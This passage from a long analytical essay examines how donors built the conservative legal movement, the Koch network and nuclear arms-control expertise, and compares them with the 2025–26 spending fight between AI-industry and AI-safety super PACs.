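Still, it is hard to say how much the report itself changed. Muehlhauser notes that other, lesser-known reports reached similar conclusions, and the writer Irving Kristol had been urging corporate donors since the 1970s to pay for serious ideas. Some lawyers at the older firms had also seen the problems. Donors might well have moved their money anyway, but perhaps later and with less agreement about where it should go.

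### How the Federalist Society worked

One of the foundations' most successful investments was the Federalist Society, which conservative students at Yale started as a debating society in 1981. Friends of theirs founded a chapter at Chicago with Antonin Scalia, then a professor there, as its adviser. In 1982 they held a conference at Yale on federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society* reports that a $15,000 grant from a group backed by Olin, Scaife and three other foundations paid for the conference. Olin then funded a speakers bureau and helped to start chapters at other law schools. By 2015 the society had chapters at almost every American law school and more than 40,000 lawyers as members, according to McGinnis (2015).

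Teles gives the Society four functions:

- **Recruitment.** It finds students and lawyers who share conservative or libertarian views and gives them something to join.
- **Training.** Members learn the arguments by debating them often, and they get practice in leadership by running chapters and specialist groups.
- **Respectability for ideas.** When a liberal professor debates a conservative idea in public, it becomes harder to treat the idea as beneath discussion.
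- **Personal networks.** Members get to know each other, so the founder of a new law firm or journal doesn't have to search for lawyers and authors from scratch. Teles thinks this may be the most important of the four.

The Society takes no positions and endorses no judicial candidates, which has kept libertarians and social conservatives in the same organization despite their many disagreements. Its debates also changed what members believed. Conservatives had long demanded judicial restraint, the view that judges should usually defer to legislatures. Over several decades they moved towards "original meaning", the view that judges should read the Constitution as people understood it when it was adopted. This view can give judges grounds to strike down laws that a restrained judge would leave alone.

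A student could move from these debates into a career. Some of the professors who encouraged the first chapters became judges, who hire recent graduates as clerks to help them research and write opinions. Steven Calabresi, one of the Yale founders, clerked for Robert Bork and Scalia. The Reagan administration was looking for committed conservatives, and membership was a valuable signal to the administration, according to Teles, who is quoted in a Claremont Review of Books review of his work. Government lawyers could then become candidates for judgeships.

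By 2005 conservative lawyers were strong enough to resist a Republican president's choice for the Supreme Court. George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, whose main qualification was her loyalty to him, according to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*. She withdrew after protests from the right, and Bush chose Samuel Alito, a judge who had been a Society member. The Society stayed out of the dispute, which bitterly divided its members.

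Under Donald Trump, the connection became much closer. Balls & Strikes' *How the Federalist Society Conquered the American Legal System* reports an estimate that 85% of his first-term appeals court nominees had ties to the Society. It adds that the three justices he appointed had been on a list that the Society's leaders curated. Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process* cites a study by Bird and McGee, who found that about 30% of federal appeals judges were active members, and that on two of the courts over half were.

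These percentages don't measure how many minds the Society changed. Once membership helps lawyers become judges, ambitious conservatives have a good reason to join whatever they think of the debates. *Four Theses on the Conservative Legal Movement* describes the Society as both a forum for ideas and a distributor of patronage. Both roles give it influence, but a donor who tries to build a similar forum might end up with only a patronage network, or with neither.

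### From the network to Supreme Court doctrine

In *It's the Network* (2013), the political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky looked for the Society's influence in the Court's opinions from 12 important cases on federalism and the separation of powers between 1983 and 2001. She traced how members, as litigators, academics, amicus brief writers and judges, passed ideas to the justices. Their ideas spread most successfully in cases where the Court moved farthest from its established doctrine.

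This makes sense because a justice who breaks with precedent can't simply cite it and needs other arguments, which the network had spent years producing. Hollis-Brusky's later book, *Ideas with Consequences*, extends the study to gun control and campaign finance. The Society publishes no membership list, so she used speakers at its national conferences to identify more than 1,000 key people. Scalia's majority opinion in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) held that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to bear arms. The Washington Examiner's *Join the Argument*, a partly critical review of her book, says few mainstream thinkers had believed in such a right some decades earlier.

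Her method works well for tracing how an argument reached an opinion, but it can't establish how the justices would have voted without the network. Justices who already wanted to change the law may have used whatever respectable arguments were available. Scalia is a particularly difficult case because he helped the Society get started and later sat on the Court it was supposed to influence. Some of the ideas in his opinions were presumably his own.

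### What the newer law firms won

The Center for Individual Rights opened in 1989 and the Institute for Justice in 1991. The Institute's founders, Clint Bolick and William Mellor, had both worked at first-generation firms. They copied the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had fought racial segregation in the courts by choosing sympathetic clients and trying to persuade the public as well as judges. The Institute's early clients included African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers whose work the government restricted. The Center paid less attention to publicity and looked for the strongest legal argument, even when the client was unpopular.

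Both firms brought their own cases and got most of their money from individuals and foundations with ideological motives. This left the Institute free to oppose property developers, who might have been donors to a regional firm. The table shows some of the newer firms' best-known Supreme Court cases, with the Pacific Legal Foundation's 1987 victory for comparison.

| Case | Firm | Dispute | Result for the firm's side |
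|---|---|---|---|
| *Nollan* (1987) | Pacific Legal Foundation | Public access as the price of a building permit | Won |
| *Rosenberger* (1995) | Center for Individual Rights | A public university's refusal to fund a religious student publication | Won |
| *Morrison* (2000) | Center for Individual Rights | Congress's power to let victims of gender-based violence sue in federal court | Won |
| *Grutter* (2003) | Center for Individual Rights | Race in law school admissions | Lost |
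| *Granholm* (2005) | Institute for Justice | State bans on direct wine shipments from other states | Won |
| *Kelo* (2005) | Institute for Justice | A city's seizure of homes for economic development | Lost |

Teles concludes that no first-generation firm came close to the newer firms' record of important, precedent-setting victories. The newer firms' strategy probably helped, but so did the timing. By the 1990s Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed several justices, so the newer firms argued before a more conservative Court than the first-generation firms had faced in the 1970s. A fairer test of the strategy would compare old and new firms that brought similar cases in the same years.

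Counting victories can also mislead. The Institute lost *Kelo*, but the ruling caused a political backlash against seizing private property for economic development. Somin, who has done a lot of unpaid work for the Institute, thinks its campaign on this issue constrained government more than the Center's lawsuits over affirmative action did. Bernstein found the argument that the Center chose the wrong opponent in *Grutter* persuasive. Unlike most state universities, the University of Michigan could spend almost unlimited money on its defence without asking the state legislature.

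The newer firms also had too few allies to enforce what they won. Officials often ignore or evade a ruling they dislike until someone sues them again. After the Supreme Court ordered an end to school segregation in 1954, it took about twenty years of further litigation, along with action by Congress, to make southern schools comply. Liberal groups could ask a large network of lawyers at private firms to bring such cases for free. Conservatives had nothing comparable when Teles wrote, and top lawyers at both newer firms said this was probably their side's greatest weakness.

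### Which of Teles's lessons have good evidence

Teles warns above all against copying the conservatives' organizations, because they were built to address problems that other movements may not have. But conservatives often copied others themselves. The regional firms copied the form of liberal public-interest groups without understanding why those groups succeeded, while the Institute for Justice took a specific method from civil rights lawyers and used it on a problem that suited it. So the warning applies mainly to people who copy an organization without asking what it was for.

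The American Constitution Society is an example of the risk. The law professor Peter Rubin helped found it in 2001 as a liberal counterpart to the Federalist Society, with its own chapters for students and lawyers. But a club could add less for liberal law students, who weren't isolated in the way conservatives had been. Many of their professors agreed with them, and they could already find work in a large network of public-interest groups. This fits Teles's warning, although one imitation is weak evidence, and luck with Supreme Court vacancies has also favoured Republicans.

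Teles's lesson about independence from business has better support, because it rests on a comparison between two sets of firms with broadly similar aims. But the newer firms specialized, brought their own cases and found different donors at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

He also argues that major change usually comes from new organizations. The newer firms fit this pattern, but the Pacific Legal Foundation changed direction within a year. Southworth found that the founders of the newer groups typically came from older ones. So some of the money that donors thought they had wasted on the regional firms had paid to train the people who replaced those firms.

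Other lessons come from a single case or from several parts of the same movement. Teles praises the foundations for facing harsh criticism, but we don't know how many movements commissioned an equally honest report and still declined. He observes that Manne's course and the Federalist Society built strong networks because people came for the ideas and made friends and allies along the way. Both examples come from conservative law, and we can't learn from them what happens when a donor sets out to build a network directly.

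The lesson about evaluation is the least secure. Teles thinks the patrons did well to make many bets and trust their own judgment of people, without demanding numbers. But no comparable group of conservative legal patrons relied on measurement, so we can't compare the results. Bernstein also gives an example of that trust going wrong. In 2000 the Olin Foundation was delighted that 61 of its former fellows at Yale had become law professors. Bernstein, who had been one of the fellows, says Olin's scholarship money simply replaced financial aid that Yale would have given them anyway, and he doubts that the fellowships significantly changed anyone's career. The foundation could have learned about the aid by asking Yale.

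### Patrons or presidents

A rival explanation is that conservatives changed the law because Republicans won elections and appointed judges. Bernstein points out that Teles's book contains little about Reagan's appointment of prominent scholars such as Richard Posner to the appeals courts, or about Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. Teles also relied heavily on interviews with the movement's leaders and on their internal documents, which may have made their organizations look more important than they were.

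In *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, Schambra (2006) also gives the patrons a smaller role, though he worked in conservative philanthropy himself. He argues that liberal government programmes were already in trouble in the 1960s, before most of the conservative think tanks existed. He also argues that wealthy people would have paid for free-market economics anyway, and that religious leaders would have defended traditional values. He thinks the foundations' indispensable contribution was to fund scholarship on the American founding, which gave the quarrelling parts of the movement a common language. Neither he nor the people who give the foundations most of the credit offer much direct evidence of what would have happened without the foundations.

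Elections clearly mattered, since only a president can nominate a federal judge. But the Claremont review notes that Republican presidents had long failed to reverse the liberal trend through appointments alone. The Miers nomination suggests one reason. Bush already had a vacancy to fill, and the network influenced whom he chose. How much this mattered depends on how differently Miers would have voted from Alito, which nobody can know. Most likely, patrons and presidents made each other more effective. Teles wrote in 2008 that conservatives had learned to compete with the liberal legal network but had not displaced it. The later wave of appointments under Trump required both a prepared list and an election victory.

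### The argument over research and lobbying in AI safety

Critics within AI safety now argue that donors have put too much into research at 501(c)(3) charities and too little into 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely. By their count, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they call the biggest AI safety group of this type, spent $310,000. The industry figure covers all kinds of AI issues, some unrelated to safety rules, but the gap is still enormous. Their main point is that a company can ignore a safety technique that slows it down unless the law requires the technique.

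Tax rules encourage donors to give to charities rather than lobbying groups. Under rules that took effect in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction for the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000. The donor saves 35% of the other $975,000 in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group. Critics think the smaller gift would often achieve more, because large foundations face legal or reputational obstacles to funding these groups.

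Others in the field doubt that tax status is the real problem. Some charities that campaign on AI risk, such as PauseAI, are also short of money. Donors can't easily see what lobbyists do, so they have trouble telling which ones are good at it. The critics also undercounted Coefficient Giving's policy grants. They found three among the 158 grants it listed for 2025, but others named at least five more, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. Research also gives lobbyists something to ask for, since a law that requires safety tests won't do much good until someone has designed reliable ones.

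Horowitz's advice supports parts of both positions. He wanted donors to stop chasing quick results and win arguments in universities, which favours research. But he also wanted the movement to be close to power in Washington, and AI safety's critics want much the same. The greatest difference between the two movements is how much time they have. Conservatives were able to wait, and the Institute for Justice opened eleven years after Horowitz's report. Many AI safety advocates fear they have only a few years. If they are right, a strategy that takes decades would be too slow, however well it worked for the lawyers.

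His warning about business money applies whichever side is right. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, including some that would bind Anthropic. If the group has to decide whether to back a bill that would hurt Anthropic, it will face the same choice as the regional law firms that dropped cases to please their donors.

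## How the Koch network joined scholars, think tanks and voters

The conservative lawyers could change the law by persuading a fairly small number of judges, professors and officials. The Koch brothers wanted to shrink the state, and for that they needed legislators, who answer to voters. So in the 2000s they added a national citizen organization to the scholars and think tanks they already funded. Richard Fink, a former academic who became their chief political strategist, had earlier explained why a donor should fund all three.

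### Fink's model of social change

*The Structure of Social Change* (Fink 2012) restates a model that Fink first published in a philanthropy magazine in 1996. He wrote that universities, think tanks and citizen activist groups each tell grant-makers they are the best place for a donor's money, but he thought they needed each other. He borrowed the idea from Friedrich Hayek's account of production, in which raw materials pass through several stages before a finished product reaches the customer.

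In Fink's model, university scholars produce abstract ideas, think tanks turn them into proposals for particular problems, and citizen groups create public demand for the proposals. For example, an economist might show that licences for hairdressers raise prices without improving haircuts. A think tank then drafts a bill to abolish the licence, and a citizen group brings people who can't afford the training to the state legislature. If a donor funds only the economist or only the citizen group, nobody drafts the bill.

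The Kochs funded institutions that did each of these jobs:

- **Ideas.** The Institute for Humane Studies runs seminars and fellowships for students and young academics interested in libertarian thought. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where the terms of Koch gifts later caused a dispute, supports economists who study regulation.
- **Proposals.** The Cato Institute publishes plans for cutting taxes, spending and rules. Mercatus does some of this work too, since its scholars also write for officials.
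- **Demand.** Citizens for a Sound Economy, an advocacy group that the brothers funded from the 1980s, campaigned against taxes and regulation, partly with corporate money. Americans for Prosperity became their main citizen group after it started in 2004.

The brothers built all this gradually. In 1980 David Koch ran for vice-president on the Libertarian ticket, which won about 1% of the vote, and the brothers then gave up on third-party politics. Their institutions did not always cooperate with them. When the brothers sued for control of Cato in 2012, many people there feared it would end up supplying arguments for election campaigns. The settlement put an independent board in charge. A think tank that follows its donors' strategy closely may be more useful to them in the next campaign, but outsiders have less reason to trust its research.

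### The donor seminars

By 2003 the brothers were unhappy with the Republicans because President George W. Bush had invaded Iraq and wanted to add an expensive prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. That year Charles Koch held a seminar in Chicago for fewer than twenty business leaders, mostly his friends, who sat through dry lectures on libertarian philosophy and free-market economics. Fewer people came to the next one. The organizers then added Republican politicians and media figures to the programme, and attendance began to rise in 2006. It rose much faster after Barack Obama became president, and more than 200 people attended a seminar in Aspen in 2010.

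The network keeps its membership secret, so for *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces*, Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar pieced together tax filings, newspaper articles by donors, and programmes and recordings that journalists had obtained. They found that members promise at least $100,000 a year and meet twice a year. Over several days, members hear about threats to American freedom, the network's plans to counter them and which of its organizations will carry out those plans. Newcomers get a separate introduction to the strategy. By 2014, almost all the organizational leaders on the panels ran Koch groups.

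Donors give most of their money to groups that the Kochs and their associates control, or to a central fund that passes it on. Charles Koch said that the network raised and spent about $500 million in 2015. His interviews suggest that roughly 40% of the pledges may go to research and education, so the network kept funding scholars when it turned to elections.

The seminars leave out abortion, gay marriage and religion. Many of the donors care a lot about these issues but disagree about them, and can fund them elsewhere. Donors also meet friends at the seminars and invite others. Michael Shaughnessy, an Ohio businessman, said he joined because he was looking for something more significant than writing a cheque to a candidate.

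Central control lets the leaders change course quickly. After Obama won re-election in 2012, they postponed the next seminar from January to April so they could show donors a review of what had gone wrong. In the 2012 election cycle, about half of the money the researchers could trace had gone to outside groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association. After the review, the network kept nearly all such money for its own organizations. In 2016 it folded its separate groups for veterans, young people and Latinos into Americans for Prosperity.

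### A comparison with liberal donors

Wealthy liberals started a similar club, the Democracy Alliance, in 2005. Its founder, Rob Stein, had toured the country showing slides about how conservative families had built think tanks and media over several decades. Both clubs had billionaire members and wanted to build lasting institutions, but they spent money under very different rules.

| | Koch seminars | Democracy Alliance |
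|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 2003 | 2005 |
| Minimum payment per year | $100,000 | $200,000 in gifts and $30,000 in dues |
| Who chooses the recipients | Mainly the network's leaders | Each donor, from an approved list |
| Political groups funded in 2013–14 | Mostly eight groups inside the network | 21 recommended groups, and gifts to about 150 others also counted |
| Typical meeting | A planned sequence of talks on one strategy | Many panels on which separate groups present their work |

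Many Alliance donors arrived with favourite charities and lobbied to get them onto the recommended list. From 2005 to 2016, the number of donor units, mostly individuals and families, grew from 82 to 113, and the number of recommended groups and funds rose from 9 to 43. Each group's leader would fight to stay on the list, so the Alliance had trouble moving money to a new problem. By the middle of the 2010s, the Koch seminars were raising two to three times as much as the Alliance.

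Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues argue that these rules explain much of the difference in influence. They also consider three other explanations. By 2012 about 40% of the donors among the 400 richest Americans leaned Democratic, and the Alliance at first had more members than the Koch seminars, which counts against the explanation that rich people are mostly conservative. Koch donors were divided over social issues and over Donald Trump, which suggests that the network didn't succeed simply because conservatives agree with each other more. Fear of Obama clearly helped the network recruit donors, but it wasn't the only reason for the network's growth, since Americans for Prosperity already had paid directors in fifteen states by 2007, before he took office.

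The grants themselves are strong, direct evidence that the rules affected where the money went. It is harder to tell whether the rules also made the network more powerful, because there are only two clubs to compare and they differed in much besides their rules. The Kochs had a large fortune, decades of experience and several working institutions before the first seminar. The Alliance entered a field already full of unions and liberal advocacy groups, which might have resisted central control whatever rules the Alliance chose. The researchers also had the Alliance's internal records but relied heavily on leaks for the Koch side, and their grant figures for 2013–14 cover only about half of the Koch money.

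They also compared the budgets of the main political organizations on each side. Between 2002 and 2014, the Republican Party committees' share of the money on the right fell from 53% to 30%, while the share held by donor groups, above all the Koch seminars, grew. Changes in campaign finance law after 2002 made it harder for parties to raise large gifts and easier for outside groups. But Democrats faced the same laws, and their party committees' share held steady. The decline therefore probably had a cause specific to the right, and the Koch network is the most obvious candidate.

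### From money to state laws

In the 2014 elections, Americans for Prosperity had about as many field workers as the Republican Party, and by 2018 it had paid staff in 36 states. At the state level, it worked alongside two older organizations. The State Policy Network links conservative think tanks, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings businesses and Republican legislators together to draft "model bills" for states to adopt. The Kochs and some of their donors had supported both for decades.

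In a 2014 article, Hertel-Fernandez used leaked model bills to identify which legislators relied on ALEC. They tended to have the least help, for example in states where legislators have few staff and meet for only part of the year. This fits Fink's model, because a busy legislator who dislikes a regulation may not know how to write its repeal. A copied bill is good evidence that ALEC saved someone the work of drafting, but it doesn't prove that ALEC changed anyone's vote, since the same legislator might have found another conservative bill to support.

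The fight over Medicaid is a better test of whether the network could change a decision. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Obama's 2010 health law expanded it, mostly at federal expense, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to take part. Many business associations and some Republican governors wanted the money. Americans for Prosperity ran advertisements against Republican legislators who considered accepting it, held rallies at statehouses and filled legislators' inboxes. Its president, Tim Phillips, said the group had worked on this issue more than any other.

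Nineteen states declined to expand Medicaid between 2013 and 2016. Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Daniel Lynch compared the states and concluded that conservative networks had contributed significantly to blocking expansion in many of them. The Democracy Alliance hardly took part. Its conference programmes from spring 2010 to autumn 2015 contain only eight events that mention the health law.

Blocking a policy is usually easier than passing one, but the researchers point out that states rarely turn down billions of dollars of federal money, especially when local businesses are asking for it. This makes Medicaid the best evidence that the network did more than help its natural allies. That evidence is still limited, because the network wasn't assigned to states at random. Americans for Prosperity may have been strongest where Republican voters already hated Obama's law most, and a comparison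 of fifty states can only partly separate the network's influence from the voters' opposition.

For a 2016 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 organizations opposed to climate policy had produced between 1993 and 2013. He recorded which organizations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. He then identified themes in the texts with a topic model, an algorithm that finds words that tend to appear together. Organizations with this funding were more likely to publish polarizing texts about climate change. Their themes also differed from those of the other organizations and changed differently over time.

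This pattern could have arisen because money changed what the organizations wrote, or because donors picked organizations that already wrote what they wanted to read. Following groups for twenty years helps a little in distinguishing these explanations, but a donor can also notice that a group is moving toward the donor's views and fund it for that reason. Farrell's data are therefore better evidence that the message was coordinated than that it was purchased. The data also don't show whether the texts persuaded any voters.

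### Where Republican voters disagreed

Trump's 2016 campaign tested how much the network could do without the support of Republican voters. The Koch brothers opposed him, but some of their donors, including the Mercer and DeVos families, eventually supported him. When he won the nomination, the network moved its election money to congressional races.

In 2018 the network announced a multimillion-dollar campaign against Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium. He kept them and in 2025 introduced much broader ones. The network also lobbied for a legal right to stay for immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Congress never granted it, and the Republican Party moved towards stricter enforcement. In November 2023 the super PAC of Americans for Prosperity endorsed Nikki Haley for the Republican presidential nomination and sent canvassers to the early states. It stopped spending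 on her campaign in February 2024 after she lost in South Carolina, where she had been governor, and Trump went on to win the nomination easily.

These defeats suggest that the network was better at strengthening people who already agreed with it than at changing minds. It did well on taxes, unions and climate policy, where many businesses and most Republican politicians were on its side. It lost on trade and immigration once Republican voters had a leader who opposed its positions. Free-market scholars had argued for open trade long before Americans for Prosperity existed, but their work did not make Republican voters loyal to that policy.

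Medicaid complicates this account, because there the network defeated some of its usual business allies. But it could do so without persuading those allies. Republican legislators who feared a primary challenge had a reason to vote against expansion whatever they thought of it, and Republican voters already disliked the law. The network seems to have been able to choose which of the party's existing beliefs politicians took most seriously. That is a lot of power, but less than donors would have under Fink's model, which suggests they can create demand for whatever the scholars produce.

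A single leader's success is limited evidence, and Trump was an unusual candidate who was already famous in 2016. The network might also have kept some Republicans in favour of trade who would otherwise have turned against it, and a count of its defeats wouldn't show that.

### Koch-funded groups and AI regulation

Koch-funded groups have mostly opposed strict AI regulation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, which the Mercatus Center published in 2014, Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking a regulator first. In 2024, he proposed that Congress temporarily bar states from regulating AI. He was then at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. Americans for Prosperity supported such a moratorium in 2025.

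The idea had become a proposal backed by a citizen group, as Fink recommended. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Despite the scholarship and lobbying, many Republicans still wanted their states to keep laws that protected children or artists.

### The AI super PACs

Neither side in the dispute over AI laws has built anything like Americans for Prosperity. Both have set up super PACs, which can start buying advertisements within weeks and don't need members or local chapters. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants Congress to replace state laws with one light national framework. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and it funds a nonprofit called Build American AI.

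Its model was Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. According to a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Fairshake gave money in the 2024 elections to politicians who were likely to win anyway, and picked a few opponents to attack. One was Katie Porter, a crypto critic running for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements against her that didn't mention crypto, and she came third. Nobody can prove that she would have done better without them, but other politicians took her defeat as a warning. The post predicted that the AI version would also work, and asked readers to donate to a likely target, Alex Bores.

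Leading the Future adopted the same approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, and might never mention AI. Build American AI has also tried to reach the wider public. According to *The Influence Machine* (2026), a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI from its brief. Paying influencers is much quicker than recruiting volunteers, but an influencer has no reason to call a legislator once paid.

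Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, does not publish all its donors. It passes money to one nonpartisan super PAC, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group not use the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. But a gift that pays for other work can free up money for elections, which weakens the condition.

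The table combines federal filings from September, reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), with post-election totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter oversight of AI | One light national framework |
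| Largest known donors | Anthropic, with half of the money by September | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Raised by September 2026 | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time |

The safety side therefore reported spending slightly more on these elections, although Leading the Future had raised much more. This is a big change from 2025, when AI safety groups spent a tiny fraction of what the industry spent on lobbying. The safety side now also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic changed its position on regulation, Public First would have to replace half of its income. The Koch seminars were led by one family but drew money from hundreds of donors in many industries.

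### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety. He ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 and campaigned for independent safety tests of the most advanced models. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the government, even though a Palantir founder had donated to Leading the Future.

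Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while super PACs on the safety side spent more than $19 million for him. Over $13 million of that came from Public First's network, though a later count puts the network's spending at $15 million.

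The safety side spent more than twice as much as the industry and lost, but Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, also spent at least $10 million to support Lasher. Outside spending on the two sides was therefore much closer than the AI spending alone. The state's governor and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, also endorsed Lasher. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores's chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% on the day before the vote.

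Bores remained competitive despite $8 million in attacks, but he lost even with more than twice that amount spent to support him. Some observers think the attacks helped him by making him nationally known. His odds did improve, but the safety side's money and his own campaigning could also explain that. Much of the safety money came late, and nobody knows how the race would have gone without either network.

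Leading the Future wanted to deter other politicians as well as beat Bores, and there is some sign that it deterred them. *The Influence Machine* relays claims from AI policy staff in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. These reports are second-hand and come from people with a stake in the fight. The attack also cost Leading the Future money. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

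The industry did not gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from AI companies on either side, and he had campaigned for a national pause on building data centres.

### What the November elections showed

Leading the Future won a higher share of its races in November than Public First did, but it had given money to many candidates in safe seats, so its win rate does not show how much it affected the elections. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites *WIRED*. The best known of those who lost was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. American Mission and an allied committee had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

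Public First did better among Democrats than among Republicans. Its winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. They may have more influence in Congress than two seats would normally bring, because they already know how to draft such a law. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats in general, so the Democratic victories are weak evidence that safety money helped them win.

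Both networks had spent mostly on primaries, where few people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, shortly before the election, *The Intercept* found only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In November voters mostly choose by party, so a few million dollars from an AI group may not make much difference.

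Public opinion had also moved against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Fairshake had been able to attack candidates over other subjects because few voters cared about crypto. Its best-known success was helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, on which it spent more than $40 million, but he won a Senate seat again in 2026, partly by campaigning on worries about data centres (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

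In Fink's model, donors pay citizen groups to create demand for a proposal that already exists. AI safety advocates have plenty of public demand without having to create it, but much of it is about electricity bills and jobs. A voter who wants to stop a data centre may have no opinion on independent safety tests for advanced models. Public First can help elect politicians who benefit from the public mood, but it has no equivalent of Americans for Prosperity to get thousands of people to call their senators about a particular clause in a bill.

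Supporting a politician's campaign doesn't guarantee their support afterwards. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Still, the industry doesn't need every candidate it backs to be loyal. To pass a federal AI law, Public First needs enough allies to get it through the House, win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future can block the law at any one of those steps.

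## How nuclear arms control kept experts and proposals ready

While the Koch network tried to create public demand for its proposals, donors to nuclear arms control mostly paid experts to study treaties and weapons security. They did this for decades, including long periods when the US government did not want the experts' advice. The donors hoped that when a policy window opened, a proposal would be ready, along with someone senators already trusted to explain it. The best-documented success came in November 1991, when the Senate voted to help the Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons. Twelve days earlier, the sponsors of a similar plan had withdrawn it for lack of support.

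Donors have to fund experts and proposals in advance because a serious study takes months or years, and building trust takes longer, while an opportunity to change policy may last only weeks. A field may wait twenty years for such an opportunity, and until it comes, donors can't easily tell whether their money is being wasted.

### From Pugwash to the university centres

Under arms control, unlike disarmament, two hostile countries keep their nuclear weapons but agree on limits that make a surprise attack less tempting. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The surviving 100 could still destroy dozens of cities, so attacking would be suicidal. Now suppose the attacker builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would be nearly useless against a full attack by 1,000, but it could stop all 100 surviving missiles. A missile defence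 can therefore make a first strike more attractive, and both countries may be safer if they agree not to build one.

Scholars, mostly in universities, developed the first theory of arms control around the start of the Kennedy administration, according to Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts whom officials consult because they understand a technical subject. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models instead of experience. This probably gave the experts more influence than they would have had over taxes or schools, on which every politician already has opinions. AI safety researchers are in a similar position, since nobody has lived through the disasters they warn about.

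Adler also argues that these experts helped spread the idea of arms control to other countries. One channel was the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for Soviet and Western scientists to meet in a Canadian village. In the 1960s American scientists used such meetings to explain the argument against missile defences to their Soviet colleagues. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when President Lyndon Johnson raised it in 1967, but five years later the two governments signed a treaty that limited missile defences. How much the scientists contributed is uncertain, because Soviet leaders also had good reason to avoid an expensive arms race against a richer country.

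In the 1970s the Ford Foundation helped to establish the field permanently in universities by supporting arms control centres at Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. The centres trained graduate students and gave former officials somewhere to work between government jobs. By 1991 the physicist Ashton Carter was running the Harvard centre, and William Perry, a former Pentagon official, was leading a research team at Stanford.

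Krepon calls philanthropy central to the success of arms control. The MacArthur Foundation helped fund his book on the subject, so he is not a neutral judge. But he is right that much of the success would consist of things that didn't happen, such as nuclear explosions, and critics and funders can easily overlook them.

### Eight years of grants before the window opened

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) uses foundation reports, earlier histories and participants' recollections to reconstruct what the foundations did before the 1991 vote. Soskis did no interviews himself.

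David Hamburg became president of the Carnegie Corporation in 1982, and a year later the foundation started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. The programme paid for research on arms control and for meetings between American and Soviet scholars when the two governments were barely cooperating. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989, the last for $5 million over five years. A third funder, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, supported some of the same work.

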